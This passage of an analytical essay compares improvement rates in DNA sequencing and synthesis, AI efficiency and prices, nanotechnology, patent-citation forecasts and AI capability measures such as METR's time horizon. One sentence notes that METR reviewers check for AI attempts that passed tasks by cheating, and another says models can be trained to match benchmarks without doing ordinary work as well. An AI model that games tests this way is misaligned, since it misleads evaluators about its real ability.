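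NHGRI's chart includes a line for Moore's law that starts from the same cost in 2001 and halves every two years. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that line until 2007, although real transistor prices were falling faster than either. Sequencing costs then fell much faster than the line for four years, but have fallen more slowly than it on average since 2011. In October 2011 a genome cost 1/384 of what the line implied, and in May 2022 it cost 1/149. Because the sequencing curve is still far below the line, a quick look at the chart can suggest that sequencing costs are still falling faster.

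A single average hides this variation. The average over the whole record is 0.59, about the rate for hard disks and well below the 0.84 that Farmer and Lafond calculated, because their data stop in 2013, soon after the fast stretch. An earlier starting point would also change the average. It would rise to 0.81 if the $2.7 billion often quoted as the cost of the Human Genome Project were treated as the price of a genome in 2003. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand reject that figure as a point of comparison. Estimates of the project's cost differ over whether to include pilot work on yeast, worms and flies, and contributions from outside the United States are hard to estimate.

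### What counts as a genome

The cost per genome in the record is a calculated figure, not an amount any laboratory paid. The centres reported what they spent per million letters of raw sequence on whatever organisms they were studying, and human DNA did not make up most of their output until 2009. The institute multiplied this cost by 3,000, for the three billion letters of a human-sized genome, and then by the coverage, which is the average number of times a machine must read each letter to give a reliable result. Real projects could cost much more than the calculated figure. Wetterstrand and LoTempio give a calculated cost of $13.8 million for October 2005, but the dog genome, which was published that year and is similar in size, cost about $30 million over the life of the project.

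Sanger sequencing needed 6-fold coverage, but later machines needed 30-fold because they produced shorter pieces, so sequencing a genome in 2011 took five times as much raw sequence as in 2007. The rate in the four fast years was therefore 2.11 measured per letter, compared with 1.71 per genome. The lower figure is the better measure for someone who wants a usable genome, but the higher one may be fairer for experiments that only count how many copies of each molecule a sample contains.

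The record includes labour, chemicals, overheads and the sequencing machines, with their price spread over three years. It leaves out quality control, the development of new methods, computing equipment and nearly all analysis after the first processing, including finding and interpreting a person's genetic variants. The recorded costs also depend on already having a finished human genome. Wetterstrand and LoTempio remark that "the $1000 genome is really the $1000 alignment", because software has to line up the fragments against the reference sequence that the Human Genome Project produced at far greater expense.

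### A forecast from October 2013

Farmer and Lafond's sequencing data end in 2013, so later NHGRI data can be used to test a forecast based on them. Sequencing a genome cost $5,096 in October 2013. If the natural log of the cost had kept falling by 0.84 a year, the average rate in their data, the cost would have fallen by a factor of exp(6.72), or 829, in eight years, to about $6. The recorded cost in November 2021 was $552, about 90 times the forecast.

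This looks terrible, but the random walk model, in which every surprise stays in the total, comes with error margins, and for sequencing they are enormous. With 12 past changes and eight years to go, the typical error in the logarithm of the cost is

0.83 × √(8 + 8²/12) = 3.03

The range within one standard deviation of $6 is therefore about 30 cents to about $130. The actual error in the logarithm was 4.50, so the forecast missed by about 1.5 standard deviations. The actual cost should exceed the forecast by at least that much roughly one time in twelve. Farmer and Lafond prefer a version of the model in which good years tend to follow good years. In that version the typical error grows to 4.02, so the same miss is only 1.1 standard deviations and the chance of one at least that large rises to about one in seven. Their rate is adjusted for inflation but the $552 is not, and correcting for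 this would reduce the miss slightly.

The model passes partly because its forecast range was so wide. Its simple version gives a 95% range for the cost of a genome in 2021 from less than one cent to about $4,800, so the cost could have stayed almost at its 2013 level without contradicting the forecast. The same calculation gives a typical error over eight years of a factor of 21 for sequencing, compared with 2.1 for transistors, which have a K of 0.24 and 37 past changes.

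A forecaster using only the two years before October 2013 would have done much better. The rate over those two years was 0.21, which projects to about $960. Farmer and Lafond found that longer histories generally gave better forecasts, so this may be luck. But there was some reason to expect the shorter record to do better, because the large fall in cost had come from replacing one kind of machine with another, and the centres had finished doing that by 2013.

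### Genomes at $100 and below

The public record of DNA sequencing costs stops in May 2022. In August 2026, Our World in Data (2026), which republishes the record, was still using a copy from November 2023. Wetterstrand and LoTempio doubt that a single new curve will replace it, since many companies now sell sequencing machines that produce different kinds of data. For recent years, the main evidence is manufacturers' announcements.

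Ultima Genomics (2025), a maker of sequencing machines, cut its price by 20% in February 2025 and advertised an $80 genome. Element Biosciences (2026) then announced a smaller machine, VITARI, that could read a genome for $100. In October 2026, Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised a $60 genome. Ultima's two prices imply that its price fell at a rate of 0.17 a year, somewhat slower than in the last part of the official record, but two figures from one company's marketing are weak evidence for a rate.

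These prices cover the supplies for a run and little else. Element charges $1 per billion letters, according to the blog post *Element Previews High-Throughput VITARI* (2026), so reading a genome's three billion letters 30 times takes $90 of supplies. The machine costs $689,000, and each 36-hour run produces enough sequence for 33 genomes. If the purchase price is spread over three years, as in the official record, the machine adds about $28 to each genome when it runs continuously. In a laboratory that runs it once a week, it adds about $130, more than the advertised price of the whole genome. Ultima's machines cost more, at $850,000 and $1.25 million (*Ultima Genomics Solaris 2.0*, 2026), and need even more samples to run continuously.

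Researchers who send their samples to a shared laboratory pay for some of this. On the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Ultima Short Read Sequencing* price list, members pay $3,242 for one Ultima wafer, the disc on which the machine reads the DNA. They also pay $70 to prepare each sample, which is more than the price of the $60 genome. By the company's 2025 figures, a wafer produces 10 to 12 billion reads at 24 cents per million, enough for 30 to 36 of the $80 genomes. If the university gets the same yield and has enough samples to fill a wafer, a member pays roughly $160 to $180 per genome.

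Sequencing a genome for medical use costs even more. In August 2026 the health company Human Longevity (2026) began selling clinical-grade genomes to the public for $599. Hospitals have reported much higher costs. *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing* (McElwee, Sansom and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies that added up the cost of each step of a medical test, including the computer analysis and the specialist's interpretation. The totals ranged from £2,114 to £4,423 per genome in 2024 pounds. The studies were published between 2016 and 2024, and some used machines that are now obsolete. *Next‐Generation Sequencing in Infectious‐Disease Diagnostics* cites a similar figure of about $3,400, compared with about $200 on an Illumina NovaSeq X running at full capacity.

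It is unclear how quickly these full costs are falling. A French study in McElwee and colleagues' review put the full cost of an exome, the small part of the genome that codes for proteins, at €1,921 in 2015 and €804 in 2018. The cost fell at a rate of 0.29 a year, about as fast as sequencing itself improved over the longer run. A Canadian team, by contrast, forecast that the cost of testing a child with a heart condition together with both parents would fall by only 6% in five years.

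The answer may depend on which costs are largest. *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* found that supplies were the main expense in one cancer test, especially the flow cells where sequencing takes place. Cheaper supplies would cut the test's cost considerably. Staff and equipment costs per patient fell as the laboratory handled more cases, but data processing and storage costs hardly changed.

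Cheap genomes may also differ slightly from expensive ones. Illumina (2025) objected that its competitor Ultima measures accuracy on a subset of a standard benchmark that leaves out 4.2% of the genome. Illumina reported that, on the full benchmark, its own machine made a sixth as many single-letter errors as Ultima's UG 100 and a twenty-second as many errors involving missing or added letters. Illumina has an obvious interest in this result, and Ultima has since brought out newer machines. But if part of a price cut comes from skipping difficult regions, some of the apparent progress comes from sequencing a less complete genome.

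### Writing DNA

Biotechnologists also write DNA, by making strands with a sequence of their choice, and writing has improved much more slowly than reading. *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (Carlson, 2025) updates a long-running comparison based on price surveys and industry interviews. One of its measures is productivity, the number of DNA letters one person can process in a day with commercially available machines. Productivity in reading has grown much faster than Moore's law in recent years. The latest figures are for Ultima's UG 100, which can read more than 30,000 human genomes a year and needs about an hour of human work to start a run.

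The productivity record for writing DNA ends in 2008, because manufacturers have released no new synthesis machines or relevant performance figures since then. Carlson thinks the machines some companies have built for their own use must be substantially better. A comparison of public records may therefore overstate how far writing has fallen behind.

Prices for synthetic DNA are not much clearer. Suppliers used to build most synthetic genes from short strands made in fairly large volumes on columns, but they can now use tiny volumes made on arrays. Carlson gives a range of $0.00001 to $0.001 per letter for array-made strands. That hundredfold range equals thirteen years of progress at the pace of Moore's law, which makes it too wide to yield a useful rate of progress. It still gives a rough idea of the gap in cost between writing and reading DNA. Three billion letters of short strands would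 cost $30,000 to $3 million, before the cost of joining them and correcting errors. Reading a genome of that length 30 times costs $60 at Ultima's advertised price.

A rapid fall in the cost of one step does not make the whole field cheaper. The cost of developing a new drug, for example, has risen over the long run.

### The same AI ability for less

Two measures of AI progress resemble the cost of sequencing a genome. One is algorithmic efficiency, or the reduction in computation needed to reach a given level of performance as methods improve. The other is the price users pay for a fixed level of performance.

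In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. They placed models on the common scale of ability described earlier and estimated how quickly the computation needed to reach a given point on it falls. Sixfold a year is a rate of 1.79, a little faster than sequencing in its four best years, and it halves the required computation in under five months. An earlier paper, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), gave a lower estimate. It found that the computation needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a rate of 1.04. The two estimates use different tests of ability, so the higher one is not proof that progress sped up.

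Neither figure is in money, and computation has also become cheaper. Logarithmic rates can be added, so if methods improve at 1.79 and the computation a dollar buys grows at 0.35, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of ability falls at 2.14, or 8.5-fold a year. This assumes the two kinds of progress are independent, which is doubtful when engineers design chips and training methods to suit each other.

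Prices for users have also fallen fast. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) collected the cost of running the same benchmarks on successive models. For leading models, the price of a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming fell fivefold to tenfold a year, a rate of 1.6 to 2.3. The researchers attributed about a threefold yearly improvement to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware. For this estimate they used only models that anyone can download, to reduce the effect of competition between sellers.

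Epoch AI, a research group, had published much larger estimates a few months earlier. In *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks*, Cottier and colleagues (2025) found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the level of performance, with a median of 50. They measured the price per token, a fragment of a word that AI companies usually use as the unit for charging. Many newer models write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer, so the price per token can fall much faster than the price of an answer. Gundlach and colleagues' unit is better for a comparison with genomes because it is closer to a finished product.

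Even that unit has problems. It relies on prices, and a company that wants customers can sell below cost for a while. A cheap model may match an older one on a benchmark because its developers trained it with similar questions in mind, but do worse on ordinary work. The measured rate also depends on the starting point. The first model to reach a new level is often expensive because its developers were focused on reaching that level at all, and the easiest savings come soon afterwards, so a rate measured from that moment may be steeper than the rate a few years later.

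A more serious problem is that the record of AI prices is short, covering less than four years. DNA sequencing costs fell at a rate of 1.71 over the four years to October 2011, but at only 0.25 over the next decade. The record of training efficiency is better evidence that AI's improvement will last, because it shows an average rate of about 1.0 for more than a decade. A cautious forecaster might therefore use 1.0 for the long run and not assume that the higher recent rates will continue.

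### Why nanotechnology has no comparable record

Nanotechnology's rate depends on which products count. If computer chips do, the transistor record applies, with a rate of 0.50. Carbon black, the sooty powder that strengthens car tyres, also qualifies on size, because its particles are often only tens of nanometres across. It is one of the chemicals in Farmer and Lafond's collection, and its price fell by about 1% a year.

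Molecular manufacturing, in which machines would assemble useful objects atom by atom, has no cost series. Calculating a rate of change requires the price of the same product on at least two dates, and nobody sells anything made this way. Researchers can move single atoms with laboratory microscopes, but the cost per atom moved would mostly reflect salaries and how many atoms each experiment needed.

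Specialists would also have to agree on a unit. Sliding an atom across a cold metal surface is a different task from bonding one into a working part, and a low cost per atom is of little use if one misplaced atom spoils the part. The price of synthetic DNA might serve as a partial substitute, since DNA origami is built from it, but it does not measure the ability to assemble other materials precisely.

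Estimates of what such a factory would eventually cost cannot replace a cost record, because estimates made before anyone has done the work can be very unstable, as they were in genomics. Wetterstrand and LoTempio recount that people who met to discuss a human genome project in 1985 expected it to cost about $100 million. In 1988, a report by the US National Academy of Sciences put the cost at $3 billion to $6 billion. Plotted as a cost record, those figures would show sequencing becoming at least 30 times more expensive in three years, although only people's understanding of the job had changed.

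### The rates side by side

The rates below all measure how fast costs fell, so a higher number means faster improvement. They cover different periods, and several of the shorter periods begin or end close to a sudden change.

| Unit of output | Years covered | Logarithmic rate (per year) | Halving time | Main caveat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-sized genome, official US record | 2001–2007 | 0.43 | 1.6 years | Calculated cost, mostly from other organisms |
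| Same | 2007–2011 | 1.71 | 5 months | One change of machines; 2.11 per letter |
| Same | 2011–2022 | 0.25 | 2.7 years | 0.15 without one quarter in 2015 |
| Same | 2001–2022 | 0.59 | 1.2 years | Average of three unlike periods |
| Genome at Ultima's advertised price | 2025–2026 | 0.17 | 4 years | Two announcements; supplies only |
| Exome, full medical cost in France | 2015–2018 | 0.29 | 2.4 years | One study |
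| Synthetic DNA | None usable | Unknown | Unknown | Current prices uncertain by a factor of 100 |
| Transistor | 38 years, to about 2005 | 0.50 | 1.4 years | Does not cover today's chips |
| Hard disk storage | 20 years | 0.58 | 1.2 years | Short record |
| Most industrial chemicals | Up to 1972 | 0.10 or less | 7 years or more | Much older period |
| Computation to train AI to a fixed ability | 2012–2023 | 1.04 | 8 months | Ability measured by text prediction |
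| Same, measured with many benchmarks | Estimate from 2025 | 1.79 | 5 months | Computation, not money |
| Price of a fixed AI benchmark score | Estimate from 2025 | 1.6–2.3 | 4–5 months | Short record; prices may differ from costs |
| Product of molecular manufacturing | None | None | None | No product on sale |

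## Rates estimated from patent citations

Cost records cover a few dozen technologies, and most of biotechnology and nanotechnology has none. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) tried to fill this gap in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* by predicting an improvement rate for almost everything in the US patent system. Singh pointed out in the MIT News article *A comprehensive study of technological change* that researchers have rarely if ever measured performance over long periods in software or clinical medicine. Any comparison of AI with biotechnology depends heavily on those two areas, so a method that works without such measurements would be very useful.

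### Why counting patents does not work

The simplest way to use patents would be to count them, but the result depends on which patents count as AI. The US patent office's *Inventing AI* found that yearly applications containing AI rose from 30,000 in 2002 to more than 60,000 in 2018, doubling in about sixteen years. IPWatchdog's *Deep Learning* (2021) counted only patents on deep learning, which uses the many-layered neural networks behind most modern AI. It found four in 2015 and 824 in the first nine months of 2021, a doubling about every nine months.

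Patents also grow at a different pace from the technology they describe. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that AI patents and publications double every ten years, while computing resources double about every two. They attribute the difference to AI research also needing researchers, whose contribution has to be estimated separately. A patent count is therefore closer to a measure of effort than of results.

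### From patents to a yearly rate

Singh and colleagues used citations instead. Their method has three steps.

The researchers first sorted patents into technology domains. A domain is a set of inventions that serve one function using one body of knowledge. Solar panels and wind turbines both generate electricity, but they belong to different domains because they rely on different knowledge. To find the domains, the researchers compared the US patent classification with the international one. If many patents share both a US class and an international class, they probably belong together. In one of the paper's examples, US class 850 and international class G01Q share 568 patents on scanning-probe techniques, which examine surfaces with a very fine tip. The researchers applied this procedure to 5.1 million US patents from 1976 to 2015 and found 1,757 domains, which cover 97% of the patent system.

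The second step scores each domain by its place in the citation network. Patents cite earlier patents, which cite still earlier ones, forming long chains. A patent is central if many chains run through it, and a domain gets a high score if its patents cite very central ones. Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means* (2021), a post on an economist's blog, quotes the researchers' two explanations for why these scores might track progress. Domains with high scores may benefit more from advances elsewhere, or other fields may adopt fast-improving technologies more widely and cite them more. In the second case, centrality is a result of fast progress rather than a cause, but it could still be a useful indicator.

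The third step converts the score into a rate. Using 30 technologies with measured performance records, the researchers fitted a regression, a formula that relates centrality to the known rate. They then applied the formula to all 1,757 domains. The formula predicts the logarithm of the rate, so equal increases in centrality multiply the predicted rate by the same factor.

The paper's annual percentage rates are values of k, the logarithmic rate, multiplied by 100. Its highest rate, 228.8% a year, is a k of 2.288, which means performance increases almost tenfold each year.

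### Software first, drugs far behind

The average rate was about 19% a year, but more than 60% of the domains were below 12.5%, because a small number of very fast domains raise the average well above the typical rate. Robotics, at 18.5% a year, is faster than more than half of all domains, although a newspaper article quoted in Supply Side Liberal plays it down for being slightly below average.

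The 20 fastest-improving domains were all software. These are the figures from the 2020 paper most relevant to the three fields, with explanations.

| Domain | Rate as given | k | Yearly improvement | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network management for client-server applications | 228.8% | 2.288 | 9.9 times | 3.6 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 0.426 | 53% | 1.6 years |
| Average of all domains | 19% | 0.19 | 21% | 3.6 years |
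| Pharmaceuticals | 7.1% | 0.071 | 7.4% | 9.8 years |
| Enzymatic reactions for making and detecting biological molecules | 5.6% | 0.056 | 5.8% | 12.4 years |

The 2021 journal version kept the 1,757 domains and the 19% average, but the fastest domain and its rate changed. According to MIT News, the fastest was now "dynamic information exchange and support systems integrating multiple channels", at 216%. The slowest was mechanical hair removal and wrinkle treatment, at 2%. Because the fastest domain differed between two versions of the same study, the exact order at the top means little. The broad pattern changed less, as Magee told MIT News that the domains predicted to outpace integrated chips still relied mostly on software and algorithms.

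The figure for semiconductors is believable because it falls between two measured rates, 0.36 for computer processors and 0.50 for the price of transistors. This is a weak test, though, since processors were among the technologies used to fit the formula. The top software figure, a k of 2.288 for network management, is much harder to believe. It implies that this software became nearly nine billion times better in ten years, and it is hard to think of any feature that improved that much. AI prices have recently fallen at rates of around 2 a year, so such a pace is possible for a while, but none of these studies measured it for network management.

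### No single domain for AI or nanotechnology

Client-server software lets one computer request services from another over a network. AI is also software, but a high rate of progress in managing such networks is at best indirect evidence about AI. The USPTO found AI patents in about 9% of its technology subclasses in 1976 and in more than 42% by 2018. An AI program that reads medical scans might therefore be in the same domain as scanners, and one that steers a car in the same domain as vehicle controls.

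Nanotechnology fits the method even less well, because its products share a size, not a function or a body of knowledge. Small transistors belong with semiconductor devices, and particles that carry drugs belong with pharmaceuticals. A single rate for nanotechnology would therefore depend on how these fields were weighted. If semiconductors made up four-fifths of nanotechnology and pharmaceuticals the rest, the average would be 36% a year. With the proportions reversed, it would be 14%.

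Scanning-probe techniques are a better candidate than either, because some of these instruments can move single atoms. But the paper uses this domain only to show how the sorting works, and gives no rate for it. Even a high rate would reflect progress in microscopes more than in molecular manufacturing. Dividing nanotechnology up like this hides any improvement in the general ability to build small things. The method would count that improvement as progress in chips, drugs or instruments, so a field that supplied tools to all of them could appear to have made no progress itself.

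### Branches of AI

Rezazadegan, Sharifzadeh and Magee (2024), in *Quantifying the progress of artificial intelligence subdomains using the patent citation network*, applied the method to branches of applied and industrial AI. They chose it because AI has no precise measure for comparing the performance of different methods. Their results point to four branches as important for future progress, especially in deep learning:

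- Rule-based machine learning, in which a program learns if-then rules from data. In older "rule-based systems", people wrote the rules.
- Multi-task learning, in which one model learns several tasks together.
- Meta-learning, in which a model learns how to pick up new tasks quickly.
- Knowledge representation, which stores facts in a form that a program can reason with.

The predicted rates on this list are difficult to check against actual ones because there isn't a performance record for each branch, which is also why the researchers needed predictions. Large language models have brought much of the visible progress since 2024. They fit multi-task learning well, since one model can translate, program and answer questions, but learned if-then rules contributed little to them. The study may still identify methods that many other inventions build on, which is closer to what citations record.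 It does not provide a rate for AI as a whole to compare with the 7.1% for pharmaceuticals.

### Three rates for DNA sequencing

Estimated rates can differ widely even for what seems to be one technology, such as DNA sequencing. The official US cost record gives an average k of 0.59 from 2001 to 2022. A table of 28 technologies by Christopher Benson and Magee lists genome sequencing at 29.3% a year, and the nearest large domain in the 2020 paper, enzymatic reactions, is at 5.6%. Over ten years, these rates would make sequencing about 365 times, 19 times or 1.8 times better.

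The 29.3% is a measured rate, not a prediction from patents. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (Barry, Triulzi and Magee, 2017) reproduces the table and explains that the rates in it come from performance data. The gap between 29.3% and the cost record is therefore a disagreement between two measurements. Sequencing ranks eleventh of 28 in the table, behind magnetic resonance imaging and LED lighting, but it ranked first among Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies.

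The years covered probably explain much of this, since a record that ended before the faster machines of 2008 would miss the steepest fall in cost. A different starting point or unit would also change the rate. The technology think tank ITIF (2018) reports that the cost fell from $300 million in 2000 to $1,500 in 2016, a rate of 0.76 a year.

The 5.6% rate is a prediction from patents for a domain much broader than sequencing. The domain covers enzymatic reactions for making and detecting many kinds of biological molecule, and most of these uses need not have improved as fast as sequencing did. Sequencing machines also rely on cameras, fluid handling and computing, and patents on those parts would mostly belong to other domains. The low figure may therefore be about right for enzymatic methods as a group but useless for forecasting the price of sequencing a genome.

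*Decomposition and Analysis of Technological domains for better understanding of Technological Structure* (2016), an earlier paper from Magee's group, set out to divide domains into smaller ones because the measured change in performance depends on how a domain is defined. It used biochemical pharmacology as an example. A smaller domain would match sequencing better but summarize biotechnology less well.

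### How far the training data reach

The formula rates 1,757 domains but is based on only 30 technologies, which cover less than 15% of US patents. According to *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, Benson and Magee collected performance records for 28 of them, and colleagues added magnetic materials and hybrid corn. The list includes many electronics and energy technologies, such as batteries, electric motors and wireless transmission, but no drugs or software. Its only biotechnology entries are genome sequencing and hybrid corn.

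The highest measured rate on the list is 65.1% a year, for sending information by light. The highest prediction for software is three and a half times that, far outside the range in which the researchers could check their formula. Because the formula uses logarithms, a modest error in its slope could produce a very large error in the highest predictions. The prediction for drugs is well within the measured range, but this gives it only limited support because none of the technologies used to fit the formula is a drug.

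In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) used an earlier version of the method and found a correlation of 0.76 between a patent measure and the measured rate of improvement, so the patent measure accounted for about 58% of the variation between technologies. The result did not depend much on which technologies they included, and the measure seemed to predict rates more than ten years ahead. The later study replaced this measure with centrality and found it much more accurate.

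Barry and colleagues tested the patent method on a new case, hybrid corn. From yields reported in field trials and patent documents, they estimated that corn improved by 1.2 to 2.4% a year. The patent method predicted 1.5%, but only when they left out patents filed from 2008 onwards. Companies changed their patenting practices at about that time, and including the newer patents gave a prediction that didn't match the measured improvement. Corn's rate of improvement had not changed, so a change in how companies file patents can look like a change in how fast a technology is improving.

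AI has undergone a much larger change of this kind. IPWatchdog's chart shows 16 US deep-learning patents from 2003 to 2015. The cut-off therefore excludes nearly all the patents that mention the methods behind modern AI, and it comes two years before researchers published the transformer, the design used in most large language models. Extending the data is awkward because the method needs both classifications, and the public database that Barry and colleagues used stopped reporting the US classes in May 2015. Many AI researchers also publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them.

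Magee's group can reasonably defend the cut-off. Singh called the constancy of yearly improvement "a very strong empirical fact" in a 2020 master's thesis, and if a domain's rate stays constant, it can still be estimated from patents from before 2015. Farmer and Lafond's cost records partly support this assumption, although it failed badly for sequencing. The defence is also weaker for deep learning than for an old domain such as batteries, because deep learning had hardly any patents by then. The researchers can answer the objection about weak patenting by pointing out that the method uses the average position of a domain's patents, so it needs a typical sample, not a complete one. The number of patents in a domain was indeed a poor guide to its predicted rate. But nobody has shown that patented AI methods are typical of the important ones.

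There is also a theoretical reason to expect software to improve quickly. Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, propose that inventors constantly combine existing ideas into new ones, which makes the stock of ideas grow exponentially. How much each technology gains depends on how strongly its components interact and how much its performance changes with a design variable such as size. If changing one part disrupts several others, engineers can use fewer of the new ideas. Basnet and Magee draw on earlier work that argued that machines that carry power are harder to divide into independent parts than chips that process information. By the same reasoning, software should improve quickly and drugs slowly, since a drug acts on a body full of interacting parts. This makes the order of the fields more plausible, but it doesn't support a figure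 as high as 228.8%.

The researchers also have a commercial interest in the method, because they founded TechNext to develop it and applied for a patent on it. Singh's thesis claims only that the forecasts are "good enough" for decisions about technology. That seems fair for choosing between batteries and flywheels, where measured records exist. Supply Side Liberal recommends taking the results with "a grain of salt" and suggests a better test, picking domains at random and measuring their productivity in detail. For software and medicine, the researchers would first have to agree on what to measure.

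## Tests and other measures of AI ability

Software has no agreed unit of performance, so researchers measuring AI progress have had to invent one. Most have relied on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. But a score cannot pass 100%, and many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Three measures have no such maximum. METR's time horizon converts success on tasks into hours of human work, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Researchers reach different conclusions about when AI progress sped up and whether it is exponential, depending on which of these measures they use.

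### Task length in human hours

The tasks behind the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The AI system then makes six attempts at each task, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating. Finally METR fits a logistic curve, on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In simplified form it is

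p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls. When t equals h, p is one half. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the system succeeds on 80% of 24-minute tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. The method depends on human time being a good guide to difficulty for AI, and METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported that it predicts success strongly.

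A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, and AI systems usually finish such tasks several times faster than a person would. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, so someone who already knew the code would need less time. A thousand separate one-hour problems count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time.

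### From seven months to four

METR published its seven-month doubling time in March 2025. In January 2026 it released a new version of the test, described in *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | k, new tasks (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old figures for the earliest models) | 1.29 |
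| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 1.94 |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 2.86 |

Doubling times are shorter in the later rows for both sets of tasks, so growth has probably sped up since 2023. Steady exponential growth would give roughly the same doubling time in every row.

The two columns differ because METR re-tested 14 models with new tasks, which lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of recent ones. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 54 times that of the original GPT-4 in the old figures and is 91 times in the new ones. The doubling time calculated from those two models alone falls from 172 days to 151, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

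The evidence is weakest for long tasks. The new version has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. If those estimates are too long and the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is half the published 5 hours 20 minutes, the doubling time since GPT-4 would be 179 days. Even without such an error, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 is wide, running from 2 hours 50 minutes to about 12 hours.

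The newest models are also too capable for the test to measure reliably. A horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, doubling every 131 days, would pass 16 hours in June 2026. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. As of August it had published no horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. METR says it has limited capacity and publishes only estimates that it can stand behind. The best-known trend in AI is therefore least reliable for the strongest models. The title of METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

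### An index that rises in a straight line

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 37 benchmarks, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, so that researchers can compare models that never took the same tests. A mathematics index that Epoch AI built for comparison with the ECI shows how such a scale can work. Each question has a difficulty b and each model an ability θ, and the chance of a correct answer is

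p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty answers correctly half the time. One unit more raises that to 73%, and two units to 88%. Ability has no upper limit on such a scale, provided that somebody keeps writing harder questions. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other score follows from those two.

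Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, arrived in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Epoch AI calculated from data as of 1 September 2026 that the best score on the index has since risen linearly by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Claude Fable 5 set the last record in those data, 162.5, in June. The trend line had reached 164.5 by mid-August without a new record, but 162.5 was still within the prediction interval, which extended down to 161.2, so this is no evidence of a slowdown.

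A constant number of points each year is linear growth, whereas the time horizon grows exponentially. Yet both describe the same models.

| Model | Released | Time horizon | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 141.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 150.0 |

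From the first row to the last, the horizon doubled 6.5 times while the index rose 24 points, or about 3.7 points per doubling. At that ratio, a gain of 14 points a year implies that the horizon doubles about every 95 days, close to METR's figure for models since 2024. The index behaves roughly like the logarithm of the horizon, so exponential growth in hours shows up as roughly linear growth in points.

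This makes it risky to compare either number with the cost records. The time horizon, with a k of 1.94, seems to be improving slightly faster than DNA sequencing did in its best four years, when k was 1.71. But halving the price of a genome lets a laboratory buy twice as many for the same money, while doubling the time horizon does not make an AI system's work worth twice as much.

### Eight curves and four measures

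Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful study of whether AI progress has sped up. It fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models must write working code with few attempts and no outside tools.

| Curve | Formula for y | Pace of progress |
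|---|---|---|
| One straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Two straight lines | Separate a and b for reasoning models and others | Constant within each group |
| Straight line with at most one bend | a + bt, where b may change once | Constant before and after the bend |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises, at a speed set by p |
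| Exponential | a + b exp(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

The study used the logarithm of the time horizon, so a straight line means exponential growth in hours. The exponential curve in the table would mean that the percentage growth rate itself rises exponentially.

The researchers fitted each curve to the early models and scored its predictions for the later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They had decided beforehand to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the following six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to be progressing faster. One version included only models that set a record, and another included only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Finally, they left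 out parts of the data to see whether the best curve changed.

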